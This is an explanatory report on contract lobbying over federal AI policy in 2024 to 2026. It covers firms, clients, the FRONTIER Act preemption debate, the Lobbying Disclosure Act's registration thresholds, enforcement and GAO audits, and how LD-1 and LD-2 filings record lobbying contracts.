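# Contract lobbying on artificial intelligence policy in Washington, 2024 to 2025

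## Lobbying firms, their clients and the federal debate on AI rules

In April 2025 the AI Policy Network, a nonprofit that wants Washington to prepare for very powerful AI, hired the lobbying firm Skyline Capitol, which assigned three lobbyists, including a former congressman. Skyline Capitol's *Lobbying Registration* (2025) lists the issue as awareness of the possible benefits and dangers of transformative AI, including "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people.

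Lobbying in Washington is a paid profession with its own disclosure law. A client can employ its own lobbyists or hire an outside firm under contract, and AI has become a large part of the outside firms' work. Greta Joynes, a lobbyist at Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck, said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) that she talked about AI issues every day, but hadn't talked about them at all two years earlier.

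### What a firm sells, and how the client pays

The cheapest lobbying packages provide information. Lobbyit, a Washington firm that publishes its prices, offers a basic package in which staff track federal bills and regulations and report on the ones that matter to the client. The next tier adds alerts and monthly meetings. Direct advocacy, in which the firm argues the client's case to officials, starts at the third tier, according to Lobbyit's *The Most Affordable Government Lobbying Services Firm* (2026). Bigger firms also sell the experience their staff gained in past jobs. Tony Samp, who runs the AI policy practice at DLA Piper, a law firm whose clients include OpenAI, was the founding director of the Senate AI Caucus.

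Clients usually pay lobbying firms a retainer, a fixed monthly sum for which the firm does an agreed range of work and stays on call. Thieme (2024), in *(When) are lobbying expenditures a good proxy for lobbying activity?*, collects the reasons firms and clients prefer this to hourly billing. Much of what the client pays for is the lobbyist's connections and reputation, which do not vary with the hours worked. Maintaining access to officials also takes a lot of time that would look odd on an itemised bill. Finally, a client cannot give an outside lobbyist new orders as it would an employee, so it does better to secure the lobbyist's time in advance.

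Domestic contracts are rarely public, so the best direct evidence of how firms charge comes from contracts with foreign clients, which must be disclosed under a separate law. Thieme's supplemental appendix covers 75 such agreements that top lobbying firms filed in 2017 and 2018, and 65 of them set flat fees. In federal reports on domestic lobbying from 1998 to 2020, half of the yearly records for outside firms showed the same payment in every filing, against 24 percent for in-house lobbying. This suggests flat fees but does not prove them, because an hourly rate for the same number of hours would look identical. Some contracts combine the two methods. The Center for Public Integrity found a 2010 contract in which the Carmen Group charged a Louisiana university a flat fee, plus $1,250 an hour for any extra work by its most senior lobbyist.

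Lobbying firms' prices vary widely. Lobbyit's *Affordable Government Relations Firm* (2026) advertises full federal advocacy from $2,500 a month and puts the largest firms' fees at $25,000 to more than $100,000, though Lobbyit has an interest in making its rivals look expensive.

Lobbying totals are a less reliable measure of effort when clients pay outside firms a retainer, because the fee can stay the same while the amount of work changes. Wisconsin requires clients to report both spending and hours, and Thieme used its records for 2005 to 2018 to check whether the two move together. Changes in spending and changes in hours had a correlation of 0.87 for in-house lobbyists and 0.64 for contract lobbyists, where 1 is perfect agreement.

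### Outside firms, in-house staff, trade associations and publicists

An in-house lobbyist is employed by one organisation and knows its business from the inside. Three months after it hired the outside firm Skyline Capitol, the AI Policy Network was recruiting an in-house lobbyist. Its job advertisement, *Vice President of Government Affairs* (2025), sought someone to co-lead strategy and run the federal programme day to day. Companies also commonly use both in-house lobbyists and outside firms. OpenAI already had outside firms when it hired lobbying and policy executives away from Meta, TikTok and Google, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry’s All-Out Influence Approach* (2026). A corporation's government affairs department has to justify the cost of an outside firm along with its other costs, as former corporate clients turned lobbyists explain in Bloomberg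 Government's *Getting Into the Corporate Mindset Means Knowing Clients’ Values*.

Trade associations speak for their whole membership. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) represents technology companies. The Recording Industry Association of America represents record labels and wants copyright protection against companies that train AI on music. Associations also hire outside firms, so a company can fund a lobbyist directly or through an association.

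Public relations agencies work on what officials and voters read and hear, and do not meet with officials on a client's behalf. Lobbying firms sell messaging advice too, so the two businesses overlap. TurbineOne, a defence AI company, pays the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners for such advice. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* notes that Forbes Tate has not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so the fees do not appear in any lobbying report.

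### Two kinds of nonprofit

Two categories of nonprofit under US tax law matter here. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, a guide for Congress (Chung, 2024), describes the rules below.

A 501(c)(3) organisation is a charity. It may do only a limited amount of lobbying and may not campaign in elections at all.

A 501(c)(4) organisation is a social welfare group. It may lobby without limit and may also campaign, as long as that is not its primary activity.

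Many AI groups run both a charity and a social welfare organisation, or 501(c)(4). Charity status makes it easier to raise money, according to Bond Case Briefs' *Rules Governing Nonprofits and Political Activity* (2013), and the charity can spend that money on policy analysis and public education. The 501(c)(4) does the lobbying, which the IRS says can be its only activity. Groups have a reason to set up the 501(c)(4) early, because a charity that loses its status through too much lobbying cannot then convert into one. The AI Policy Network is a social welfare organisation, so it can lobby as much as it can afford to.

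### Frontier AI and preemption

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and by extension the companies that build them. Legislators need a more precise definition, and several have based theirs on the amount of computation used in training. The FRONTIER Act, which is the main House bill on the subject, and a failed Utah bill both set the threshold at 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

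Preemption here means a federal rule that overrides or blocks state AI laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from putting new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, however good the state's rules were. One of its sponsors now proposes "floor preemption", which would keep state laws stricter than the federal one and override only weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes both versions. Nearly all the participants below care which version Congress picks, because states are passing many AI laws. By CCIA's count, they enacted 131 of the 1,134 AI bills introduced in 2025.

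### What the participants ask of Congress

Large technology companies want one national standard. Matt Schruers, head of CCIA, argues that conflicting state requirements fall hardest on smaller businesses. "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective," he said at a debate covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). CCIA also claims that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the adoption figures are CCIA's own assumptions. A federal minimum would not give these companies a single standard, since stricter state laws would remain in force. The companies also need electricity and building permits for data centres. Congress has just passed a bill that speeds up federal permits, though it also orders regulators to shield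 households from the power costs of data centres. *Trump Gets His Permitting Overhaul As 46 Democrats Cross Over* (Lott, 2026) reports that Jared Huffman, a California Democrat who opposed the bill, called it a "wish list" for Big Oil and Big Tech.

The FRONTIER Act would regulate frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It would require audits, safety assessments and incident reports from them, and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). These companies often lobby on more immediate concerns. In early 2026 Anthropic was in dispute with the Pentagon over the limits it sets on military use of its models. The topics Anthropic raised with lawmakers included procurement, supply chain risk and acceptable use policy, according to Axios'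 *AI+ Government* (2026). OpenAI enlarged its lobbying team partly because of fights over data centres and energy.

Chipmakers, above all Nvidia, want to keep selling to China. Their best argument is that a ban gives the Chinese company Huawei a protected home market in which to improve its chips. Even *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, a Business Times opinion piece sympathetic to the restrictions, concedes that this argument has force. The GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers first claim on AI chips, but in 2025 Nvidia led the lobbying that kept it out of the annual defence bill. Senator Jim Banks, who championed the measure, told Nvidia's chief executive at a hearing in December 2026 that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose it. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*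 describes Nvidia as much weaker a year later, when it had just promised to make some foreign customers use the kind of location tracking that its industry group had called untested.

Investors want light rules for the start-ups they fund. The most active is the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder Marc Andreessen advises President Trump. In 2024 the firm took part in a loose campaign with IBM, Meta and Nvidia, telling lawmakers that strict safety rules would let China take America's lead in AI.

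Nonprofits that worry about catastrophic risk want the government to be able to detect danger early and act on it. Legis1, a site that summarises lobbying filings, lists the AI Policy Network's subjects as preparation for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work), limits on the spread of advanced models, testing, and legal liability. People who share this worry can disagree about the remedy. One safety group complained that a bipartisan House draft of June 2026 did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further than the FRONTIER Act by banning the release of superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists.

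Consumer and privacy groups focus on existing harms, and much of the law they rely on is state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has opposed every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws since December 2025. It called the White House's proposal "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). EPIC's director, Alan Butler, would accept a federal law that matched the strongest state protections.

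The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause exempts state rules that protect minors. A group concerned only with child safety could therefore accept a bill that EPIC would oppose.

The nonprofits have different goals. If Congress offered strict federal testing of frontier models in return for a block on state AI laws, the AI Policy Network would get much of what it wants, but EPIC would lose what it has spent a year defending. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, proposes that Washington handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and that states handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. That might suit both camps of nonprofits, but CCIA's members would still face fifty sets of rules on most of what they sell.

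### Federal events, 2023 to December 2026

The latest entries draw on Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, as well as on sources already introduced.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Senators Chuck Schumer and Todd Young convene forums on AI with executives and advocates | Bloomberg Government |
| 2024 | The senators' roadmap for AI regulation covers jobs, transparency and bias | Bloomberg Government |
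| January 2025 | Trump returns to office; his administration rescinds Biden-era AI restrictions | Bloomberg Government |
| 1 July 2025 | The Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill | Broadband Breakfast |
| December 2025 | The administration agrees to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers | Lau and colleagues |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 sets up a task force to sue states over AI laws and withholds some broadband funds | Broadband Breakfast |
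| 20 March 2026 | The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Broadband Breakfast |
| 4 June 2026 | Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan release a draft with three-year preemption | Roll Call |
| 16 June 2026 | 203 state lawmakers sign a letter against a three-year freeze on state AI laws | Broadband Breakfast |
| 1 July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission seeks comment on a claim that federal rules already preempt some state AI laws | Broadband Breakfast |
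| 23 July 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act | Broadband Breakfast |
| September 2026 | Sanders and Casar introduce the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Crowell & Moring |
| 3 November 2026 | Democrats win majorities in both chambers of Congress | Lau and colleagues |
| 19 November 2026 | Trahan proposes to turn the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause into a floor | Broadband Breakfast |
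| 1 December 2026 | The House gives final passage to the permitting bill | Lott |
| 3 December 2026 | Senate Banking chairman Tim Scott clears three chip export bills for the defence bill | Eastland |

As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI. The three chip bills are closest to enactment because they are part of the defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The FRONTIER Act is much less certain. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan has not released the full revised text, that Obernolte has not endorsed her changes, and that she may go ahead without him. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress from January, but Trump can still veto what they pass. Lobbyists had begun shifting their attention to Congress before the election. After the White House handed the question to lawmakers in March, several told Bloomberg Government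 for *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going* (2026) that they would spend more of their time on Capitol Hill.

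## Who must register as a lobbyist, and who need not

Many people can legally try to influence federal AI policy without appearing in a lobbying report. The Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) covers only paid work that meets thresholds for how often a person contacts officials, how much time the lobbying takes and how much money is involved.

Congress passed the LDA in 1995 to replace a 1946 law that hardly anyone obeyed. The older law did not cover the executive branch, yet it required details as small as cab fares. The Supreme Court narrowed it in 1954, and the Justice Department then gave up enforcing it, according to the American Bar Association's *Lobbying Law in the Spotlight* (2011), a report by a task force of lobbyists, lawyers, academics and public interest groups.

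### Four definitions

The terms below come from the U.S. Code, the official compilation of federal statutes.

A *lobbying contact* is a spoken, written or electronic communication to a covered official on behalf of a client. It must concern federal legislation, a regulation or other federal policy, the running of a federal programme (including contracts and permits), or a nomination that needs Senate approval. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the President and Vice President, everyone in the Executive Office of the President, generals and admirals, and the political appointees who run the agencies. Most career civil servants are not covered, so a company that argues about AI testing standards with a career engineer at an agency makes no lobbying contact. The statute also exempts nineteen kinds of communication.

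*Lobbying activities* are lobbying contacts and the work that supports them, such as planning, research and coordination with other lobbyists. Research counts only if the person doing it intends at the time to use it in contacts. A memo written for a lobbying meeting is therefore a lobbying activity, but a think tank's public study of AI risk does not become one just because a lobbyist later takes it to a meeting.

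A *lobbyist* is an individual whom a client employs or retains for pay, who makes more than one lobbying contact for that client, and who spends at least 20 percent of the time they work for that client on lobbying activities over a three-month period.

A *lobbying firm* is any business with at least one employee who is a lobbyist for someone else. A self-employed lobbyist counts as a firm.

A lobbyist's employer must register. A lobbying firm registers separately for each client, and an organisation with in-house lobbyists registers once for itself. An organisation that hires an outside firm and has no lobbyist of its own does not register, because the firm's filing discloses the relationship.

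### Applying the tests

The Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate, who receive the filings, explain in their *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) how to apply the definitions. The guidance has no legal force and does not bind prosecutors, but it includes many practical examples.

A person counts as a lobbyist for a client only if they make more than one lobbying contact over the whole period of work for that client, so the second contact can come in a later quarter. Calls to two officials on the same day count as two contacts. A call that breaks off and resumes later can count as one contact, but conversations with the same official on different days normally count separately.

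The 20 percent test applies to the time a person works for one client, so an outside lobbyist meets it much more easily than an in-house one. A full-time employee works about 520 hours in a quarter and would have to spend 104 of them on lobbying to meet the test, while an outside lobbyist who works only 20 hours for a client would need to spend four.

A firm need not register for a client if its lobbying income from that client does not exceed, and is not expected to exceed, $3,500 in a quarter. For an organisation with in-house lobbyists, the quarterly limit is $16,000 in total lobbying expenses. Both amounts took effect on 1 January 2025, replacing $3,000 and $14,000. By law, they are adjusted for inflation every four years and rounded to the nearest $500. The limit for firms had not risen since 2013, according to Inside Political Law's *LDA's Registration Thresholds Increase for Lobbyist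 Employers and Lobbying Firms* (2025).

Almost any paid advocacy contract exceeds the limit for firms. Even Lobbyit's advertised minimum for full federal advocacy, $2,500 a month, comes to $7,500 a quarter. The in-house limit is also easier to reach than it looks, because the total includes fees to outside firms and the cost of non-lobbyist staff who support the work. A trade association that spends $10,000 on its own lobbying and $7,000 on an outside firm must register if at least one of its employees is a lobbyist. A firm that works for free has no income from the client and need not register.

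Registration is due within 45 days. Under the guidance, that period starts when a client hires someone to make more than one contact, or when that person makes a second contact, whichever comes first. (The statute itself refers to the first contact.) A firm hired on 1 May to lobby must therefore register by mid-June, even if nobody there has yet called an official. A firm hired only to monitor an issue has no duty to register until it makes contacts or expects to, so cheap packages that only track bills can stay out of the public record. Once a firm has registered, it must report every quarter, even if it did nothing, until it formally ends the registration.

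### Six hard cases

A former member of Congress who advises a client on strategy but makes no lobbying contacts himself is not a lobbyist, no matter how much the client pays him. His advice may still count as lobbying activity. *Lobbyist Association Content to Tread Water* (Wang, 2012) calls this the "Daschle Exemption", after the former Senate majority leader Tom Daschle, who spoke only with clients and did not register.

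A whole firm can avoid having to register in this way. In one example from the guidance, a lawyer spends 25 percent of his time for a client on lobbying but contacts no officials, while his colleague contacts officials but spends only 15 percent of her time for the client on lobbying. Neither is a lobbyist under the law, so their firm need not register for that client even if it earns more than $3,500 from the work. The former member's legal position would change if he started calling old colleagues. Asking about a bill's status is normally exempt, but under the guidance, such a call from a former chief of staff to her old boss would probably count as an attempt to influence him.

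An AI researcher who briefs congressional staff at their request usually need not register. If she explains in person, on her employer's behalf, what a bill should contain, she makes a lobbying contact, even though she was invited. The exception for answering officials covers only written replies to requests for specific information. But she is a lobbyist only if she makes more than one such contact and spends at least a fifth of her working time for that employer, over three months, on the briefings and preparing for them. Working at a public university would not exempt her, because the statute's exception for public officials leaves out university employees.

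A nonprofit employee who spends 15 percent of her time lobbying Congress does not legally count as a lobbyist, even if she meets Senate staff every week. If none of her colleagues is a lobbyist either, the nonprofit need not register, however much it spends on lobbying. If a colleague is a lobbyist, the cost of this employee's lobbying counts towards the nonprofit's total lobbying expenses.

Whether she must register depends on how her lobbying hours are spread over the year. Someone who averages 15 percent over a year may well pass 20 percent in the three months when Congress is debating a bill. It also depends on how the nonprofit hires her. Fifteen percent of a full-time quarter is 78 hours. If the nonprofit hired her as a consultant to do only those 78 hours of lobbying, she would spend all of her time for that client on lobbying. She would then have to register if her fee exceeded $3,500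 and she made more than one contact.

Testimony to a congressional committee does not count as a lobbying contact, whether the witness speaks at a hearing or submits a statement for the record. The exception does not cover private conversations before or after the hearing. An executive who testifies about chip exports and then visits several senators to press the same points makes lobbying contacts during those visits. Time spent on the testimony can then count towards the 20 percent threshold, if the testimony supported the visits. Written comments in an agency's public proceeding are also exempt, and these comments make up much of what companies and nonprofits send to regulators about AI.

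A campaign urging the public to call senators never requires registration on its own, even if it costs millions of dollars. The advertisements address the public, and communications through mass media are exempt in any case. An organisation that has already registered for other reasons must report part of the cost. In the guidance's example, a company that wants a road built pays for a lobbying plan and for advertisements asking citizens to contact their representatives. The company reports the cost of producing the plan but not the media fees.

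**Lobbying state legislators does not fall under the LDA**, because they are not covered officials, though the state may have its own lobbying law. An employee who spends 85 percent of her time on state AI bills and 15 percent on Congress is below the federal threshold and need not be listed as a federal lobbyist. But if state lobbyists help to prepare material for use in Congress, a registered employer must count that time as a federal lobbying expense. This is likely to come up in the fight over preemption.

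The last two cases can differ for charities, which may calculate their lobbying expenses under tax law. Tax law counts state lobbying and appeals to the public, and a charity that uses this method cannot subtract those costs. Its reported total may therefore include advertising and state work that another organisation would leave out.

### Enforcement

The Clerk and the Secretary review the filings and ask for corrections, but they cannot punish anyone. If a lobbyist does not respond properly within 60 days, the Clerk and the Secretary refer the case to the US Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia, which emails, writes or calls to get the missing report. A knowing violation can bring a civil fine of up to $200,000, and one that is also corrupt can bring up to five years in prison.

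Prosecutors seldom take civil or criminal action against lobbyists. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, reviews lobbyists' compliance every year. According to GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), the US Attorney's Office had received 12,391 referrals for the filing years 2016 to 2025. By December 2025, lobbyists had filed what was missing in about 46 percent of these cases. The office reported no civil or criminal action in 2025.

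Officials there told GAO that they had enough authority and resources. The permanent team consists of one full-time coordinator and three part-time paralegals, with attorneys assigned as needed, and the office planned to replace an investigator who retired in 2025. In 2011, however, the American Bar Association task force blamed poor enforcement on the lack of an administrative agency that could write rules, investigate and impose penalties. It wanted a body with those powers to take over the job.

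The referrals all concern reports that lobbyists or registrants failed to file. Someone who should have registered but never did has no report due in the system, so the referral process is unlikely to catch them. GAO does not look for such people in its audit either, because the law does not require it to.

### What the auditors found

For its latest audit, published in June 2026, GAO took a random sample of 101 quarterly reports from the 71,497 filed for the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025. It excluded reports that showed no activity or less than $5,000. The auditors interviewed the lobbyists or their representatives and asked for documents to support what they had reported.

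| Item in the quarterly report | Estimated share fully documented |
|---|---|
| Income or expenses | 94% |
| General issue areas | 87% |
| Lobbying of the Senate, where reported | 84% |
| Lobbying of the House, where reported | 82% |
| Federal agencies lobbied, where reported | 81% |
| Names of individual lobbyists | 80% |

The margin of error is up to 10 percentage points, or 14 for federal agencies. The law does not require lobbyists to keep these documents, so a missing one does not show that a report was false. The money figures are the best supported, since only about 2 percent of the reports with documents for income or expenses differed from those documents by $10,000 or more.

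Disclosure of past government jobs is much worse. Lobbyists must list covered official positions they held in the twenty years before they first lobbied for the client. GAO looked up their careers on firms' websites and in LegiStorm, a database of people who work in Washington, and asked about apparent omissions. It estimates that lobbyists may not have properly disclosed these positions in about 22 percent of reports, plus or minus 9 points. A count of former officials among AI lobbyists based only on the filings will therefore probably be too low.

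The review prompted lobbyists to amend nine of the 101 reports. GAO also checked 160 of the separate half-yearly reports on political contributions against election records. It estimates that 7 percent of all such reports left out at least one contribution.

GAO also found that its audits for 2016 to 2024 had understated compliance on some items by up to 11 points. It corrected the errors, so the new figures cannot be compared with those in the original reports.

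### Should the 20 percent test go?

Critics mainly complain that the test exempts serious, paid lobbying by people who also do other work. The American Bar Association task force wanted to abolish the test and keep only the money thresholds. Trevor Potter, one of the task force's chairs, argued that "someone can do a whole lot of lobbying" for a client and still stay under 20 percent, according to HuffPost's *American Bar Association Takes Aim At Lobbying Law Loopholes* (2011). He suggested a limit of 12 hours a quarter instead. The Sunlight Foundation's *Improving Federal Lobbying Laws topic of ABA Task Force Report* (2011) used the same figure and called the existing test a major loophole. Twelve hours is a little over 2 percent of a full-time employee's quarter, and the nonprofit employee with 78 hours would be far over that limit.

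The bar association itself was more cautious in the policy it adopted in August 2011. According to Roll Call's *ABA Calls for Tougher Lobbying Rules* (2011), it asked for a "reasonable" lower threshold without naming one, and wanted to spare smaller groups undue expense.

The following year the lobbyists' professional association, the American League of Lobbyists, proposed dropping the 20 percent test for outside lobbyists and lowering it to 10 percent for in-house ones. It also wanted outside lobbyists to have to register after a single contact. Wang, a political lawyer who had once been a registered lobbyist, thought this would barely affect prominent lobbyists, who have to register for at least one client anyway. He expected it to cover people whom few would call lobbyists, such as a junior associate who spends a few hours helping on a campaign and makes one call. That associate would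 then have to disclose past jobs and political contributions, and could face fines or even criminal charges for mistakes. Wang also doubted that firms split work among their staff to keep each person under 20 percent, since clients pay for people who know their issues well.

The First Amendment right to petition the government, which some defenders of lobbying invoke, is a better argument against restricting lobbyists' access to officials than against making them register. Charles Fried, a Harvard law professor who chaired the task force, invoked it strongly in his preface to the task force's report to oppose the Obama administration's restrictions on access, but he supported wider disclosure.

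Congress has not adopted any of these proposals, so the 20 percent test still stands. Abolishing it would not affect citizens who write to their senators, because nobody pays them to do it. Many small nonprofits would also stay exempt because they spend less than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. For example, an employee who costs $120,000 a year and spends 15 percent of her time lobbying adds only $4,500 a quarter to that total. A nonprofit with four such employees would reach $18,000 and have to register.

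The change would therefore mainly affect larger organisations where many experts each spend a little time on Congress, a description that fits think tanks and AI companies better than ordinary petitioners. The burden is harder to judge. In GAO's interviews, 85 of 95 lobbyists found the quarterly reports very or somewhat easy to complete, but all of them were already registered. An economist or engineer who talks to Congress twice a year might find the reports harder.

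Smaller nonprofits that hire outside firms could also have to register, because the firm's fees count towards the $16,000 threshold. The firm's filings already disclose the contract, but the public would also learn which of the nonprofit's own employees had lobbied and how much it spent in total.

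## How a lobbying contract is recorded in federal filings

On 11 March 2026 Jonathan Hale, a lobbyist at the Washington firm Neil Hill Global Strategies, signed an LD-1, the federal form that registers his firm's work for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that lobbies on AI policy. The LD-1 opens the public record of a contract. After registering, a firm files a quarterly report, the LD-2, for as long as the registration lasts. Registrants must also file the LD-203, a report on political contributions, twice a year, according to GAO. The client's payments appear only in the LD-2.

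### The registration, line by line

Hale's form, Neil Hill Global Strategies' *Lobbying Registration* (2026), contains these entries:

| Line | Subject | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Effective date | 19 November 2025 |
| 2 | House and Senate identification numbers | 77474 and 401110447 |
| 3 to 6 | The firm | Neil Hill Global Strategies LLC, 1717 K Street; "Consulting and government affairs" |
| 7 to 9 | The client | ARI; "Non-profit focused on public interest advocacy related to artificial intelligence" |
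| 10 | Lobbyists and their past government posts | Jonathan Hale and Narda Jones, with eight and four job titles |
| 11 | General issue codes | SCI, CSP, CPI |
| 12 | Specific issues | "Regulation of artificial intelligence" |
| 13 | Other organisations that fund and direct the lobbying | None named |
| 14 | Foreign entities with a stake in the client or control over it | None named |
| 15 | Lobbyists' convictions for bribery, fraud and similar offences | None named |

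The effective date is the day the duty to register arose, which is usually the day the client hired the firm to lobby. It also determines which quarter the first report covers. Because the effective date was in November 2025, Neil Hill owed a report for the last quarter of that year, although the contract covered only six weeks of it. The report was due on 20 January 2026, according to the Clerk of the House's *Notices and Announcements*.

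The Senate's database of filings gives the same client a separate identification number for each registrant. ARI is client 59694 in its own reports and client 71710 in Neil Hill's, and its name is written slightly differently in each. Someone who searches for only one of those numbers will miss the filings under the other.

Line 10 lists past jobs. Hale listed several posts as counsel and adviser to Senator Maria Cantwell, others with the Senate Commerce and Small Business committees, and two at the State Department and USAID, the foreign aid agency. Jones also worked for Cantwell and the Commerce Committee, and was chief of staff at the Federal Communications Commission and director of legislative affairs at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The form has no column for dates, so it doesn't show the order in which she held these jobs.

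Legis1 nevertheless reported that the two had "no prior congressional experience" and concluded that ARI seemed to be relying on technical knowledge of AI over access to officials. The filing does not support that conclusion, because both lobbyists had worked for a senator and a Senate committee. Readers can easily catch the mistake by opening the registration, but a later quarterly report might not list those jobs. A firm has to disclose a lobbyist's past government posts only once for each client, so a blank in a later report does not mean that the lobbyist never worked in government.

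Line 13 covers only organisations that contribute more than $5,000 a quarter to the lobbying and also take an active part in planning or directing it. The Clerk of the House and Secretary of the Senate treat a donation on its own as a passive role, so a donor could give ARI millions of dollars without being listed if it left the lobbying strategy to ARI. In one of the Clerk and Secretary's examples, ten organisations each give $50,000 to a coalition, and a vice president of one of them helps direct the coalition's lobbying. The coalition's registration must name that organisation.

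Nothing on the LD-1 shows what the client will pay or how long the contract will run.

### A late filing or an amendment?

The top of the LD-1 has boxes for a new registrant, a new client of an existing registrant, and an amendment. Hale signed 112 days after the effective date, but a firm has 45 days to register. The filing was 67 days late if it was Neil Hill's first registration for ARI, but if it was an amendment, the original may have been on time.

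The dates fit both explanations. Legis1 gives 9 January 2026 as the day ARI hired the firm. That date could come from an earlier version of the form with a different effective date, or it could be the day Neil Hill first filed, or another error by Legis1. The date matters because a January start would have meant that Neil Hill owed no report on this contract for 2025. No earlier version of the form has surfaced to show what Hale corrected, if anything.

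Another of the firm's filings offers a little help. Neil Hill Global Strategies (2026) amended its contribution report for July to December 2025, and the database labels the new version "Year-End Amendment". A firm files such a report only for a period in which it was registered, which fits a contract that began in November. A registration for a different client would explain it equally well. (The only item in the report is $100 for a campaign for governor. The LD-203 covers federal candidates, and only from $200, so the firm did not have to disclose it.)

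The LD-2 also has a box for amendments. One record in the U.S. Senate database, for example, is labeled "4th Quarter - Amendment" and shows expenses of $300,000. An amended report has its own entry, so anyone adding up a year's lobbying must leave out the version it replaced.

Plain-text copies of the printed forms can lose the ticks in the boxes and even the dollar amounts. The database also supplies filings through an API, which lets other software request them as structured data. These records have labelled fields for the type of filing, the dollar amount and any termination date, so they are more reliable for counting.

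### What goes into the quarterly report

The LD-2 is due 20 days after the quarter ends. An outside firm files one for each client and reports its income from that client. An organisation with in-house lobbyists files one for itself and reports its expenses.

Income means what the firm earned from lobbying during the quarter, even if the client pays later. It includes costs that the client reimburses, such as travel, but not fees for work unrelated to lobbying. A firm whose retainer also covers public relations advice must therefore estimate how much of the fee was for lobbying. The LDA requires only a good-faith estimate.

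Some contracts make the fee depend on the result, where other laws allow it. In the guidance's example, a client hires a firm on these terms in January, and the firm lobbies through the first quarter without success and reports income of less than $5,000. It succeeds in the second quarter and reports the whole fee then. A jump in reported income can therefore reflect work the firm did months earlier.

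A firm can also report income without any lobbying activity. If a client pays $3,500 to keep a firm on call while the client's issue is dormant, the firm ticks "No Lobbying Activity" and still reports the income as less than $5,000.

The form lists the money first, then has a separate page for each issue code. Each page has space for the specific issues, the lobbyists who worked on them and the bodies they contacted. The firm picks the bodies from a fixed list that includes the Senate, the House and federal agencies. It must name every lobbyist who worked on the issue, including those who prepared material but spoke to no officials. It does not name people who helped but do not meet the legal definition of a lobbyist.

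A firm reports a newly assigned lobbyist in its next quarterly LD-2 report. A lobbyist who joins an existing contract on 1 July can therefore meet Senate staff all summer before the firm has to report her name on 20 October.

A firm ends a registration by ticking the termination box and giving a date. If a client hires a firm on 1 June for thirty days, the firm must register by 15 July and file its second-quarter report by 20 July, but under the guidance it can wait until 20 October to file the termination. The contract can therefore still look open in the filings more than three months after the work has ended.

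### Rounding

A filer with less than $5,000 in income or expenses ticks a box and gives no figure. A filer with $5,000 or more rounds the amount to the nearest $10,000, so a firm that earned $5,700 reports $10,000.

Rounding hardly matters for large clients. ARI reported expenses of $230,000 for the third quarter of 2024, which means the actual figure was between $225,000 and $235,000, a rounding error of at most about 2 percent. The error can be serious for small contracts, and if the client pays a flat retainer, it repeats every quarter instead of evening out over time.

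Lobbyit's advertised minimum comes to $7,500 a quarter, which the firm would round to $10,000 in its filings. Over a year, the filings would show $40,000 for a $30,000 contract. A client paying $4,000 a month would spend $12,000 a quarter, which also rounds to $10,000. The two contracts would look identical in the filings, although the second costs 60 percent more. A client paying $1,500 a month would spend $18,000 a year but add nothing to a total of reported fees, because each quarterly payment is below $5,000.

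This affects small nonprofits more than technology companies. A comparison of two nonprofits' small contracts may be a comparison of rounding errors.

### Expenses under methods A, B and C

An organisation with in-house lobbyists has to work out its own lobbying costs, including staff time, fees to outside firms, travel and a share of office costs. If a chief executive who is not a lobbyist flies to Washington to see one official, the ticket counts.

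The organisation can choose among up to three definitions of lobbying, depending on its tax status, and must tick a box to show which it used.

| Method | Who may use it | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|
| A | Any organisation with in-house lobbyists | Lobbying as the LDA defines it |
| B | Charities that report their lobbying costs to the IRS | Lobbying under the tax rules for charities, including state lobbying and appeals to the public |
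| C | Businesses, trade associations and others that calculate lobbying costs under the tax code's rules on deductions | Lobbying under those rules, including state lobbying and appeals to the public |

Outside firms cannot choose a method, because they report income.

The choice of method can change the reported total a great deal. Suppose an AI company spends $200,000 in a quarter on lobbying Congress and $300,000 on lobbying state legislatures. It would report $200,000 under method A and $500,000 under method C, because it could not subtract the state work. A charity that reports under tax law could not subtract it either. The tax definitions cover fewer executive branch officials, so a company that lobbies mainly federal agencies might report less under method C than under method A.

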